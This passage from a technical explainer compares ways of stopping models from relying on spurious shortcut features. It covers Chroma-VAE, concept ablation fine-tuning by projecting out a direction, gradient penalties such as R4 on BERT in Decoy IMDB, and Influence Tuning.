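Another option is to remove the unwanted property. Chroma-VAE, an earlier method, trains a classifier on a small part of the compressed list, which tends to capture the shortcut, and then trains the final classifier on the rest. Pal and colleagues found that its advantage largely disappeared when the final classifier was a logistic regression or a small neural network. They explain that the remaining numbers still contain the shortcut on a smaller scale. The original final classifier compares distances between examples, so such small differences barely affect it, but a neural network can amplify them with larger weights.

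*Concept ablation fine-tuning* applies removal to language models. A language model represents each piece of text as a list of internal numbers, $h$. If a direction $u$ of length 1 represents an unwanted concept, the removal step replaces $h$ with

$$h - (h\cdot u)\,u$$

during further training. The later layers then receive no signal along $u$. A function that is flat only at the training values can escape a gradient penalty but not removal, although the same information may remain in other directions.

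Removal also differs from a penalty in its effect on a shortcut the model has already learned. In the two-weight model, setting the shortcut $x_1$ to zero during training makes the loss gradient with respect to $w_1$ zero, so $w_1$ changes only through any weight decay. If $w_1$ was zero, the model never learns the shortcut, but if it was already large, the model uses the shortcut again as soon as $x_1$ returns. A penalty would reduce $w_1$. For a pretrained language model, removal during further training is therefore better suited to preventing the model from learning a new shortcut than to erasing one it already uses.

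Penalties on text have another difficulty. A gradient measures the effect of small changes in the numbers that represent a word, but such a change usually doesn't produce another word. R4's penalty still reduced BERT's reliance on a planted word in Decoy IMDB. *Influence Tuning* (Han and Tsvetkov, 2021) addresses spurious correlations differently, using attributions to training examples to guide updates to the model.

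Decoy IMDB is much simpler than open-ended writing by a large model. The task has two possible answers, and a mask can cover the planted word exactly. In ordinary writing, a shortcut might be a confident tone that runs through a whole answer and is carried by the same words as its content. The experiments on BERT and on images don't show whether a penalty or removal would change the rule a large language model learns in that situation. Testing this would require training the model on examples where tone and content always point to the same answer, then giving it examples where they conflict.
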